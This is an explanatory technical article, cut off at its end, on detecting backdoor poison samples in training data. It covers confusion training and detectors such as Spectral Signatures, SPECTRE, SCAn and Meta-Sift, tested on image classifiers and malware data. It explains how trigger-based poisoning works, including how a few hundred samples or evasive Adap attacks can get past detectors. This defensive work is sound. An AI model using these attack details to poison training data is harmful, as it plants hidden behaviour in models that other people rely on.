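# Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples by Confusion Training and Related Methods

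## Backdoor poison samples and two ways of looking for them

In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker alters a small number of a machine-learning model's training examples, called poison samples, so that the trained model gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The model works normally on other inputs. Training sets now come from many sources that nobody can check in full, so defenders want to find the poison samples before they train a model for use. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) divides detection methods into two kinds. Post-hoc detection trains a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way and then looks for traces of poison in that model. Proactive detection changes the training procedure so that poison and clean samples behave differently. The paper's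 own proactive detector, confusion training, produces a throwaway model that still fits the poison samples but no longer fits the clean ones.

The usual example of a backdoor is in a US street sign classifier from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign had a special sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes how the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with the sticker, labeled as speed limits, to the training set. Testing the classifier on ordinary photographs of signs will not reveal the backdoor, because none of them show the sticker.

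Triggers can be far less conspicuous than a sticker, and the attacker needs few examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. One of their triggers was a single grey pixel near the corner of an aeroplane picture, which could pass for a bit of cloud. They labelled the poisoned pictures "bird". With 250 poison samples, their models classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as a model trained on clean data, and put close to 90% of triggered test images in the target class.

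An experiment by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) in *Demon in the Variant* helps explain why so few examples are enough. They poisoned GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset, with 200 triggered images from a single class, which made up 0.5% of the training set. The trained model assigned more than half of the triggered images from all classes to the target label. When they pasted the trigger on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the model assigned 98.7% of them to the target. The model had learned to link the trigger to the target label largely independently of the rest of the picture, and most of the detectors below exploit that independence.

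### The threat model and the four measures

Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter a limited part of the training set, never more than half, and knows the victim's model architecture, training algorithm and possible defences. The attacker cannot control the training run or the environment where the finished model operates. The attacker picks *k* of the *n* image-label pairs (*x*, *y*), replaces each chosen image with a triggered version T(*x*), and replaces its label with L(*x*, *y*). L usually returns the target class, but in a clean-label attack it keeps the correct label. The attack succeeds if the trained model is about as accurate on ordinary inputs as an unpoisoned one and classifies a large share of triggered inputs as the target class.

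The defender receives the dataset after the attacker has finished with it and may inspect it, process it and train any number of models on it. The defender also holds a reserved clean set of trusted images, which is too small to train an accurate model (250 to 2,000 images in the CIFAR-10 experiments). Some detectors, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, are designed to work without any trusted data.

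Two of the four standard measures describe the detector:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the poison samples that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the clean samples that it flags by mistake.

The other two describe a model, with or without a defence:

- Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs, drawn from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target class.

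To get ACC and ASR for a detector, Qi and colleagues delete everything it flags and train a new model on the remainder.

A defender ultimately cares about ASR, which does not fall steadily as TPR rises. One example is Adap-Patch, one of two evasive attacks from *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022). Qi and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 150 poison samples. A detector that looks for artefacts in the images' frequency spectrum caught 65.3% of them, leaving about 52, and the retrained model still had an ASR of 98.5%. Another detector, SPECTRE, caught 77.8%, leaving about 33, and the ASR fell to 1.1%. The two detectors also deleted different clean images, so the number of remaining poison samples may not explain the whole gap. Still, a backdoor seems to need some minimum number of examples, and a detector has to leave fewer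 than that. The paper's own cut-offs are a TPR above 80% for a detector and an ASR below 20% for a defence, so SPECTRE succeeded here only as a defence.

### Why most flagged examples are harmless

TPR is a fraction of the poison samples and FPR is a fraction of the much larger set of clean samples, so a detector with a low FPR can still flag more clean samples than poison ones. At a poison rate of 0.3%, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images include 150 poison samples and 49,850 clean ones. Against Adap-Blend, the companion of Adap-Patch, confusion training reached an average TPR of 96.2% at an FPR of 3.5%. At those rates it flags about 144 poison samples and about 1,745 clean ones, so over 90% of the samples it removes are clean.

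The proportion depends heavily on the poison rate. The table varies only that rate, with TPR and FPR held fixed, and its figures are calculated rather than taken from experiments.

| Poison rate | Poison samples | Poison flagged | Clean flagged | Harmless share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 150 | 144 | 1,745 | 92% |
| 1% | 500 | 481 | 1,733 | 78% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2,405 | 1,663 | 41% |

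At the 0.3% rate the FPR would have to drop below about 0.3% before poison made up half of the flagged set.

This hardly matters if the defender wants to filter the training set. After the deletions in the Adap-Blend case, the retrained model had an ACC of 92.8%, against 94.0% with no defence, and the ASR fell from 84.8% to 2.2%. Most users would accept losing 1,745 good images out of nearly 50,000 for that result. It matters a great deal to an analyst who wants to find the trigger or trace the poison back to a supplier, because they have to go through about thirteen flagged images for each poisoned one. The size of the flagged set also doesn't prove that an attack took place, since confusion training still flagged 2.2% of the images, or about 1,100, in a CIFAR-10 training set with no poison in it.

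### Post-hoc detection

To use a post-hoc detector, the defender first trains a model on the suspect data as usual, so the model learns the backdoor. The defender then records some property of how the model processes each training example and splits the examples by that property. The best-known detectors use the latent representation, the vector that the network computes for an input just before its last layer produces a label. They rely on latent separation, the tendency of the vectors for poison and clean samples to form separate groups.

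There are good reasons to expect such groups. Chen and colleagues point out that the backdoored model gives a genuine speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label for different reasons. It responds to speed-limit features in the first image, and to stop-sign features together with the sticker in the second. Tran and colleagues add that the trigger alone predicts the label so well that training favours features that amplify the trigger. When they tried their method on the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

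Their detector, Spectral Signatures, computes an outlier score. For each class it averages the representation vectors, subtracts the average from each of them, and finds the direction *v* along which the remainders vary most (the top singular vector). The score of an example is the square of its component along *v*:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is the representation of example *i* and R̄ the class average. The defender deletes the highest scorers in every class, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poison samples expected, and retrains from scratch. So the budget largely fixes the false positives in advance. With 150 poison samples in CIFAR-10 it comes to 225 deletions in each of ten classes, 2,250 altogether, and even a perfect ranking gives an FPR of 4.2%.

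A lemma in the same paper gives a condition under which this works. Let *p* be the poison share of the class and σ² an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. If the squared distance between the two group averages is at least 6σ²/*p*, then some cut-off along *v* leaves less than a fraction *p* of each group on the wrong side. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues admit that the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary. The distance it requires between the averages grows as the poison share shrinks, from about 11σ at a share of 5% to about 24σ at 1%. The method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where every attack configuration reached a 100% ASR, even at a poison rate of 1%.

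*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the Spectral Signatures score can fail when there are few poison samples. In a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoor starts to work at around 64 poison samples, but Spectral Signatures fails between 64 and 256 and removes the backdoor reliably only from 512 upwards. In the range where it failed, it deleted clean images, and the trigger worked more often on the retrained model than on a model with no defence. The score relies on the top singular vector, which may capture ordinary variation among clean images of a class instead of the difference caused by the trigger. The poison samples then go undetected because they stand out only along a direction of low variance.

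SPECTRE repairs this by whitening, or rescaling the data so that the clean samples vary equally in all directions. Any direction that still stands out is suspicious. Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean samples, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned samples, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which a small fraction of bad data cannot distort much. The estimator needs far more data than a class provides (5,000 images, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers), so SPECTRE first projects the vectors down to a small number of dimensions. The method is sensitive to that number. In one test, a moderate 60 dimensions made it fail completely, so Hayase and colleagues added a procedure for choosing the number.

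The last step computes the quantum entropy (QUE) score, which weights the directions of the whitened data by how much excess variance they carry. A parameter α sets how strongly the top directions count. At α = 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of the vector, and as α approaches infinity, it becomes the squared component along the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In a test with 250 poison samples and a trigger split over two pixels, scoring by length missed 69 poison samples, scoring by the top direction missed 97, and scoring with an intermediate α missed 30.

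Activation Clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, divides each class into groups rather than using a direction. It takes the last-hidden-layer activations of all examples with a given label, compresses them with independent component analysis, and splits them into two clusters with the 2-means algorithm. Since 2-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, further tests are needed to detect it. One test compares the clusters' sizes, because clean classes tended to split about evenly, while poison formed a small cluster of its own. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the points. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for this score if no trusted data are available. A slower test deletes a cluster, retrains the model, and checks how the new model classifies the deleted examples. If the new model classifies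 most of the deleted "speed limit" examples as stop signs, they are probably poison.

Activation Clustering analyzes each class separately, while SCAn (the Statistical Contamination Analyzer), from Tang and colleagues, also uses what the other classes have in common. It treats each representation as a sum, *r* = μ + *e*, where μ is the identity of the class and *e* is variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class. That is plausible for faces and traffic signs, since every class is seen in a similar range of light and angles, but less obviously true for a class of dogs and a class of ships. The defender estimates the distribution from a small clean set, which was between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set in the experiments. SCAn then uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the vectors in each class fit better as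 one group around a single identity or as a mixture of two groups around two identities. It flags a class as contaminated if the mixture fits much better. Because it uses information from other classes, SCAn can separate groups that overlap too much for 2-means.

### When the signal is weak

All four detectors rely on ordinary training to separate poison samples from benign ones, and the defender cannot control whether it does. The most common reason for failure is a low poison rate, which a sensible attacker would choose. The lemma of Tran and colleagues requires a larger separation when the poison rate is lower, which is consistent with the failures between 64 and 256 poison samples. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) names single-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and benign representations do not separate well, although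 Tran and colleagues had removed such backdoors. The two findings are compatible if the number of poison samples and the detection statistic matter as much as the trigger.

SPECTRE's results also depend on the dataset. Qi and colleagues tested it against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, at a poison rate of 5%. SPECTRE caught 88.7% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB. Part of this gap may come from their set-up, which searches only the highest-scoring half of the classes and so could have missed the target class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), a study of attacks on methods that compress a training set into a few synthetic images, gave SPECTRE the target class in advance, and the results still varied. SPECTRE separated the poison on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy never exceeded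 50% on STL10.

For the same dataset and attack, the model's architecture can affect how strong the separation is. Under Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues saw much stronger separation in a standard ResNet18, an image network with 11.2 million parameters, than in a cut-down ResNet20 with 270,000. A defender who trains the smaller network to save time may lose the signal without noticing.

Some attacks leave very little for a detector to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) ran Spectral Signatures on the class known to be poisoned, where 100 of the 800 images were poison, and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of source and target class it found none of the poison, and in the best case it found about half. Flagging at random would have found about 17 poison images. The poisoned and genuine images barely separated in the representation, and the score evidently ranked the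 poisoned ones as more typical of the class. Attackers can also aim for this result deliberately, as the Adap attacks do.

### The proactive alternative and Corollary 5

Qi and colleagues argue that these failures share one cause, which is that the defender trains the model exactly as the attacker expects and then hopes for a usable signal. They say this wastes a "home field" advantage, because once the attacker has handed over the data, the defender controls everything that follows and does not have to train a good model. A model used only for detection may be useless as a classifier, provided that it responds differently to poison and clean samples.

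They put the contrast in the form of two optimisation problems. Let φ be the property on which the detector relies, for example the latent representation, and let ξ be the decision rule that turns φ into "poison" or "clean". Write D̃ for the poisoned dataset, A for the ordinary training algorithm and ε for the highest FPR the defender will accept. Post-hoc detection (Definition 3 in the paper) is the problem

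Q̃ = max over ξ of TPR(φ, θ̃, ξ), subject to FPR(φ, θ̃, ξ) ≤ ε, with θ̃ = A(D̃).

The model θ̃ is given, and the defender searches only for a rule. Proactive detection (Definition 4) is the problem

Q* = max over ξ and A* of TPR(φ, θ*, ξ), subject to FPR(φ, θ*, ξ) ≤ ε, with θ* = A*(D̃).

Here the defender also chooses the training algorithm A*, which in the paper includes data processing and the choice of architecture. Corollary 5 then states that Q* ≥ Q̃ for fixed φ, ε and D̃.

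The proof is that the defender can always set A* = A, which gives back the post-hoc problem, so the best result over the larger set of choices cannot be worse. This shows that letting the training algorithm vary loses nothing in principle, but it doesn't show how to find a good one. The defender can't carry out the maximisation directly, because computing TPR and FPR requires already knowing which samples are poison.

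Taken literally, the definitions make the inequality even weaker, because they put no restriction on ξ. If φ is the latent representation and no two training images have exactly the same vector, then some rule flags the vectors of all the poison samples and no others. Q̃ is therefore already 100%, and Q* cannot exceed it. Such a rule existed in every failure described above. Spectral Signatures and its successors failed because they had to find a rule without labels, and neither definition includes this difficulty.

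The corollary also holds fixed two quantities that vary in practice, one of which is the property φ. Confusion training mainly checks whether the model's prediction agrees with the label in the dataset, rather than using the latent representation. The corollary therefore does not rank it above SPECTRE, which uses a different φ. The corollary does apply when comparing prediction agreement before and after the defender changes the training. An ordinary model fits nearly all of its training data, poisoned or not, so agreement reveals almost nothing until the training changes. Being able to choose A* therefore helps a lot here, but this follows from the particular φ and not from the inequality. The defender must also choose some φ. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detection is ill-defined without assumptions about the data or the attack, and that every existing defence makes such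 assumptions, explicitly or implicitly. A proactive detector replaces one assumption with another, which may be better.

The dataset D̃ is the other fixed quantity. The defender has a home advantage because the attacker cannot interfere after handing over the data. But in the threat model the attacker may know the defence beforehand, and an attacker who expects a particular A* can prepare different poison for it.

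The case for proactive detection therefore rests on experiments, which mostly favour it. In Qi and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, confusion training with a ResNet18 found more than 90% of the poison in every attack, while each of the four latent-separation detectors missed most or all of it in at least one. But a defender can also choose a bad A*. When the researchers replaced the ResNet18 with a VGG16 or a DenseNet121, two other common image networks, the results varied widely between attacks and the detector often failed.

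## Setting up a run and judging the result

To use confusion training, a defender needs a clean set, an architecture for the throwaway model and about twice the computing time of an ordinary training run. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. Nearly all of these experiments used small image classifiers, so the figures below may not apply to larger models or other kinds of data.

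### The steps of a run

The defender first trains a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns the real task and any backdoor. The confusion step comes next. It consists of 6,000 further updates, and each one uses two batches. One batch comes from the suspect data, with its labels unchanged. The other is the confusion batch, which consists of reserved clean images with random wrong labels. The loss for each update is

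ℓ = [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(confusion batch)] / λ

where λ is 20, so the confusion batch counts 19 times as much as the suspect one. The wrong labels destroy the link between the ordinary content of an image and its label. They leave the link between the trigger and the target class intact, because no image in the clean set carries the trigger. The result is the throwaway model, or inference model.

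The clean set's random labels change at every step, because with fixed labels the network could memorise both sets and match every label in the suspect data, and the detector would then flag all of it. The random labels also never match the image's true class, so the model's predictions match clean labels less often than chance (10% for ten classes). The defender doesn't have to label the clean set by hand, because the ordinary model's predictions are accurate enough to show which label to avoid.

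One round rarely separates poison from clean samples well enough, so Qi and colleagues run six. After each round they sort the whole dataset by loss and train the next round only on the samples with the lowest loss. They keep 50% of the dataset for the second round, then 20%, 4%, 2% and 1%. On CIFAR-10, the last round trains on 500 images. If all 150 poison samples of a 0.3% attack remain, they make up 30% of that set, and the backdoor is much easier to learn than the ordinary task.

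The last step narrows the search to suspicious classes, much as SCAn does. For each class, the detector splits the images into those whose labels the inference model reproduces and those it gets wrong. It reduces their latent vectors to two dimensions, then compares how well a single Gaussian fits the whole class with how well separate Gaussians fit the two groups. If the two Gaussians make the data more than twice as likely per image, the detector treats the class as a possible target and flags the images in it whose labels the inference model reproduces.

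### The size and origin of the clean set

The default clean set has 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Qi and colleagues also tried smaller sets on CIFAR-10, down to 250 images. The table compares results with 2,000 and 250 images for some of the attacks.

| CIFAR-10 training set | TPR, 2,000 clean | TPR, 250 clean | FPR, 2,000 clean | FPR, 250 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | – | – | 2.2% | 12.5% |
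| BadNet (visible patch) | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 14.4% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 84.3% | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 92.7% | 3.5% | 21.4% |

A small clean set mainly increases false positives. It represents the clean images less well, so the confusion batches break fewer of the ordinary links between images and labels, and the inference model still fits many clean images. Among the eleven attacks, SIG and Adap-Blend had the two extreme FPRs. The retrained models still had an ACC between 91.7% and 92.7%, and the ASR never exceeded 5.2%.

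On CIFAR-10, 250 images were enough for filtering but not for an investigation, because in the Adap-Blend case the detector flagged about 77 clean images for every poison sample. The flagged set averaged about 10,800 images, more than two classes of 5,000, so the final step must have left images from several unpoisoned classes in it. Losing clean images from a few classes matters more in a dataset where some classes are already small, and the overall ACC can hide the damage. A defender with a small clean set should therefore check the accuracy of each class after retraining.

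The origin of the clean set may matter as much as its size. Qi and colleagues drew theirs at random from the test split of each dataset and used the rest of the split for evaluation, so their clean images had the same cameras, framing and mix of classes as the training images. They suggest that a defender could take and label their own photographs, but they did not test such a set. Confusion training breaks only the links between features and labels that the clean set contains. If the training data include kinds of images that the clean set lacks, the inference model may keep fitting them, and the detector would flag them as poison. False positives would probably rise, as they did with small clean sets, but the 2023 experiments did not measure this effect.

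The experiments also use a clean set assumed to contain no poison. Judging by the algorithm, a few triggered images in that set could seriously weaken detection. The ordinary model has learned the backdoor, so it would predict the target class for such an image, and the confusion step would then give the image any label except the target. These updates carry 19 times the normal weight, so they would train the inference model to ignore the trigger, and the poison would no longer stand out from the clean samples.

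Other defences are known to be this fragile. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five that rely on clean data. One was the frequency detector from the Adap-Patch example above. Given 100 clean images, it caught 99.95% of BadNets poison samples, but when one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3.11%. Another method, which repairs a backdoored model using 1,000 clean images, normally cut the ASR to 12.6%. When eight of the 1,000 were poisoned, the ASR after repair was 81.8%.

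### Extracting a clean set from poisoned data

A defender whose data all come from untrusted sources has no obvious place to get a clean set. Picking images at random is risky even at low poison rates, since 2,000 random images from a CIFAR-10 training set with 0.3% poison would include about six poison samples. Meta-Sift (Zeng et al.) tries to extract a clean subset from the poisoned data.

It relies on the fact that poison samples differ from clean ones in their features, their labels or both. A model trained only on clean samples should therefore have a high loss on the poison. Meta-Sift looks for the split of the dataset *D* that makes this loss as high as possible. Let *B* be the part used for training, L the loss on a sample *z* and θ the model's parameters. The problem is

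maximise over *B*: Σ L(θ*(*B*), *z*), summed over the samples *z* outside *B*,

where θ*(*B*) is the model that minimises the total loss on *B*. The part *B* must contain the majority of the data and the same number of samples from each class. If poison is in the minority, the best *B* should consist of clean samples.

Training a model for every possible split is infeasible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 instead of making a yes-or-no choice. A small network with about 100 nodes computes this weight from the sample's loss. This network and a classifier together form a "sifter", which is trained in two passes over the data. The first pass is ordinary training with all weights equal to one. For each batch in the second pass, the method makes a trial update of the classifier, uses the result to update the weighting network, and then makes the real update of the classifier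 with the new weights. It enforces the majority condition by stopping after one such pass, which keeps most weights high.

A single sifter's result is noisy because it depends on the order of the batches. Zeng and colleagues train five sifters, each on a copy of the dataset with random crops, rotations, flips and blurring. They then average the weights and take the highest-scoring images in each class. In a BadNets test on CIFAR-10, one sifter could select up to 1,550 images without including any poison, five could select 5,170, and ten could select only slightly more.

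In all twelve attack settings on CIFAR-10, the best 1,000 images contained no poison. This held when the poison made up 40% of the attacked classes. At 50%, where poison is no longer in the minority, the subset contained between 24% and 63% as much poison as a random sample. The researchers put the reliable limit at about 5% of the dataset, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and just under 2,000 for GTSRB. Confusion training uses about that many by default. Selecting the images takes around eight minutes for CIFAR-10, much less time than running the detector.

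Qi and colleagues mention Meta-Sift as a possible source of clean data for confusion training, but they did not test the combination. Meta-Sift tends to select images that a model fits easily and that survive cropping and blurring, so its selection probably under-represents unusual clean images, which confusion training needs in its clean set. The twelve settings in which Meta-Sift was tested also left out TaCT and the Adap attacks, which add cover samples, images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. Meta-Sift may select these images as clean because their labels match their content. A defender who uses Meta-Sift should at least take fewer images than the limit allows and inspect them.

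### Architecture and cost

ResNet18 is the safest choice of architecture. With ResNet18 or MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, confusion training found close to 100% of the poison in most attacks at an FPR below 5%. The failures with VGG16 and DenseNet121 occurred even though Qi and colleagues had optimised the settings for each network separately. They argue that confusion training needs a network that is easy to train, whereas VGG16 has no skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer) and DenseNet121 is very deep. This explanation fits the results, but it is based on their experience rather than a controlled test, since the four networks differ in many other ways.

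The inference model doesn't have to match the model that the defender wants to deploy. It only produces a list of samples, so a ResNet18 can clean data for a much larger network. Tuning the settings is harder if the defender has to use an unfamiliar architecture, for instance because the data aren't images. The defender then has to compare TPR and FPR across settings, and calculating those rates requires known poison samples.

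Confusion training requires a moderate amount of compute. On one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, it took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 93 for GTSRB, compared with 77 and 41 minutes for Spectral Signatures. These times exclude training the final model, which every detector requires. Most of confusion training's time goes to the ordinary training at the start of each round. Later rounds use progressively smaller parts of the data, so this training processes only about 1.8 times as many images over all six rounds as a single full training. The confusion updates add a little more.

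The artifact appendix that Qi and colleagues published with their code gives rough totals of 160 hours of computing for the ImageNet experiments and 3 hours for the malware experiments. Each total covers several attacks, so a single run takes less time.

### The main evaluation

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, with three independent runs per attack. The attacks included visible patches, faint patterns blended over the whole image, triggers that differ from image to image, clean-label attacks, and three attacks designed to suppress latent separation. For each attack, they tried to use the lowest poison rate that still gave a high ASR. Eight of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks used a poison rate of 0.3%, and the highest rate on either dataset was 5%.

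Across all twenty cases, confusion training had an average TPR between 94.2% and 100%, an FPR of at most 3.5%, and an ASR after retraining of at most 3.7%. None of the fourteen other defences in the study got the ASR below 20% in every case where it was tested.

The table compares confusion training with SCAn and SPECTRE, the two strongest latent-separation detectors. Each cell under a detector gives TPR / FPR / ASR after retraining, in per cent. The Blend attack overlays a faint pattern on the whole image. The TaCT attack links the trigger to the target only for images from one source class.

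| Dataset and attack | ASR, no defence | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 100 | 100 / 1.5 / 0.8 | 100 / 2.0 / 0.8 | 100 / 1.0 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 93.9 | 87.7 / 0 / 2.0 | 88.7 / 22.7 / 2.7 | 96.5 / 0.3 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 99.6 | 0 / 1.6 / 98.0 | 100 / 2.0 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.5 / 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 100 | 0 / 2.0 / 99.6 | 77.8 / 2.0 / 1.1 | 96.0 / 2.8 / 1.4 |
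| GTSRB, Blend | 98.2 | 95.5 / 2.3 / 37.0 | 98.7 / 8.1 / 14.6 | 100 / 0.4 / 1.4 |
| GTSRB, SIG | 52.9 | 64.3 / 1.0 / 26.5 | 39.1 / 8.5 / 35.2 | 100 / 0.5 / 0.4 |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 99.8 | 100 / 2.6 / 0.1 | 0 / 5.5 / 100 | 98.5 / 2.4 / 1.9 |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 93.9 | 0 / 0.8 / 92.7 | 0 / 3.5 / 93.4 | 98.3 / 1.6 / 0.3 |

The rows lean towards difficult attacks, and on easy ones such as BadNet the three methods perform about equally. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE also brought the ASR below 5% in every row. SCAn was slightly better than confusion training against TaCT on GTSRB. The advantage of confusion training is its consistency. Each of the other two is excellent in some rows but useless in another, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack they face.

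The comparison was not entirely even. Qi and colleagues used the true number of poison samples to set how many samples SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures removed. This helped the baselines, because a real defender wouldn't have that number and confusion training did not get it. But the same team also designed confusion training, chose its settings and ran all the competing methods, and developers usually know how to get the best out of their own method. Retests by other groups would therefore be more useful than greater precision in these tables.

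On CIFAR-10, the TPR stayed close to 100% for most attacks at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. It dropped somewhat at 0.1% (50 poison samples) for SIG, the Adap attacks and Dynamic, which gives each image its own trigger. It also dropped at high rates for Adap-Patch.

### ImageNet and malware

The largest test used ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Qi and colleagues planted BadNet, Blend and a patch-based attack called Trojan, each at a poison rate of 1%, and reserved 5,000 clean images. Confusion training with a ResNet18 found at least 99.5% of the poison at an FPR of about 0.1%. Retrained models had an ASR of 0.1% or less and an ACC of about 67.5%, the same as without filtering.

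The ImageNet training set contained roughly 13,000 poison samples, and the detector flagged around 1,300 clean images along with them, so only about one flagged image in ten was harmless. On CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poison rate, the proportions were nearly reversed. The team guesses that the FPR was lower on ImageNet because a larger and harder task makes clean images more difficult to memorise while the confusion batches interfere. That is reasonable, but the higher poison rate also accounts for part of the drop in the share of flagged images that were clean. The ImageNet tests also left out the evasive attacks and low poison rates that cause trouble elsewhere.

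The team then used the cleaned data to train a ViT-B/16, a much larger image transformer. It reached an ACC of 80.6–80.8% and an ASR of 0 across the three attacks. These results, each from a single run, support filtering with a small model and deploying a large one, at least for attacks that the small model can expose.

The experiments on Ember, a malware detection dataset, test confusion training on data other than images. The dataset describes each of 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, by 2,351 numerical features. One attack could alter any feature, and the other could alter only those that an attacker can change in a working program. At a poison rate of 1%, confusion training found 99.9% of the poison samples from the first attack and 99.8% from the second. The ASR fell from 84.0% and 62.1%, respectively, to 0, and the ACC dropped from about 99.1% to 98.8%.

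With poison in the Ember dataset, the FPR was 3.0%, or about 18,000 clean programs flagged alongside 6,000 poison samples. Without poison, it was 4.0%, or about 24,000 programs. Unlike the image datasets, Ember has only two classes, so a wrong label can only be the opposite one, and the labels in the confusion batch cannot vary from step to step. The inference model can therefore learn to swap the two labels instead of learning nothing. Detection works equally well in that case, because a model that swaps the labels also disagrees with the labels of clean samples.

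### What a flagged set proves

Confusion training flagged more images in the clean versions of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB than in the poisoned ones, so a high count does not by itself indicate an attack. In CIFAR-10, the published rates amount to roughly 1,100 false alarms without poison and about 650 flagged images with BadNet poison. In GTSRB, they amount to about 1,300 false alarms (3.3% of the images) without poison and about 390 flagged images with it. This is probably because a backdoor gives the inference model something easy to fit and makes the target class stand out, whereas without one the later rounds concentrate on whichever clean images are easiest.

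A high TPR can also mislead, because the poison samples a detector misses may be enough for the attack to succeed. The Blend attack that Qi and colleagues ran on GTSRB used about 390 poison samples. Activation Clustering caught 95.6% of them, which left about 17, and the retrained model still had an ASR of 71.8%. SCAn left about 18, and the ASR was 37.0%. Both detectors failed as defences even though they exceeded the paper's 80% TPR cut-off for detection, which would have allowed about 78 poison samples to remain.

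About 17 samples were enough here, whereas about 33 were too few in the Adap-Patch example. The number an attacker needs evidently depends on the trigger and the dataset, so no fixed TPR guarantees safety. Researchers can check the ASR after retraining because they planted the trigger, but a defender doesn't know the trigger and has to rely on indirect checks.

### Signs of a failed run

The method's design suggests several warning signs that a defender can look for without knowing the trigger. Qi and colleagues did not test these signs as diagnostics, so they are reasons to recheck the result but cannot prove that a run succeeded or failed.

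- The inference model labels clean images correctly more often than chance. To measure this, the defender has to keep part of the clean set out of the confusion batches. A rate well above 10% in a ten-class task means that the confusion step was too weak, and the FPR will be high.
- The inference model gets those held-out images wrong but agrees with most labels in the suspect data. It has then memorised the training set, and agreement no longer separates poison from clean samples.
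- The flagged images fill most of several classes, as must have happened with the 250-image clean set. An attack on a single target class would not produce this.
- Two runs with different random seeds flag largely different images. Poison samples share a trigger and should turn up every time, whereas the clean images that a model happens to fit may change.
- The retrained model loses much of its accuracy in one class, which suggests that the detector removed many good examples from it.

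An empty or nearly empty result is the hardest to interpret, because the data may be clean or the confusion step may have destroyed the backdoor along with everything else. To help tell these apart, the defender can add a few poison samples with their own trigger to a copy of the dataset and run the whole procedure on it. The code released by Qi and colleagues includes scripts for this. Its basic test plants BadNet poison in CIFAR-10 at a rate of 1% and reports TPR and FPR. If the detector misses the planted samples, the settings or the architecture are wrong for this dataset. If it finds them, the procedure works for triggers about as conspicuous as the planted one. A test with a bright patch proves little about a faint pattern, so it is better to plant several kinds of trigger, at a rate as low as the one the defender fears. The defender can also use the planted samples to tune an unfamiliar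 architecture.

A defender can also inspect the flagged images by eye, but this works only for some attacks. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave them sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each set containing 10% poison from one of sixteen attacks. The experts caught about 92% of the images with a wrong label and no trigger, and about 89% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label. When the attacker had changed the picture but left the label correct, they missed more than 86%, hardly better than guessing. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and people might do better with larger ones. Even so, a defender shouldn't put flagged images back into the training set merely because they look normal.

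The retrained model can help sort the flagged images, as in the slower test of Activation Clustering. If the cleaning removed the backdoor, that model should assign a mislabelled poison sample to its original class. When it assigns many flagged images from one class to other classes, an analyst can look for a feature they share, paste it onto clean images and run the retrained model on them to estimate the suspected trigger's ASR directly. If the retrained model instead predicts the labels the flagged images already have, the images may be clean or clean-label poison, or the backdoor may have survived, and this test can't distinguish between these cases.

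## Other detectors that use training to expose poison

Confusion training checks whether a deliberately damaged model still reproduces the labels in the dataset. It needs labels, and it works only if the confusion batches break the ordinary links between inputs and labels while leaving the link between trigger and label intact. Other methods change the training in ways that avoid one or both of these requirements. Some return a list of suspicious samples, as confusion training does. Others reject triggered inputs after deployment, or aim to train a clean model directly on the poisoned data.

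### Samples that a model learns too early

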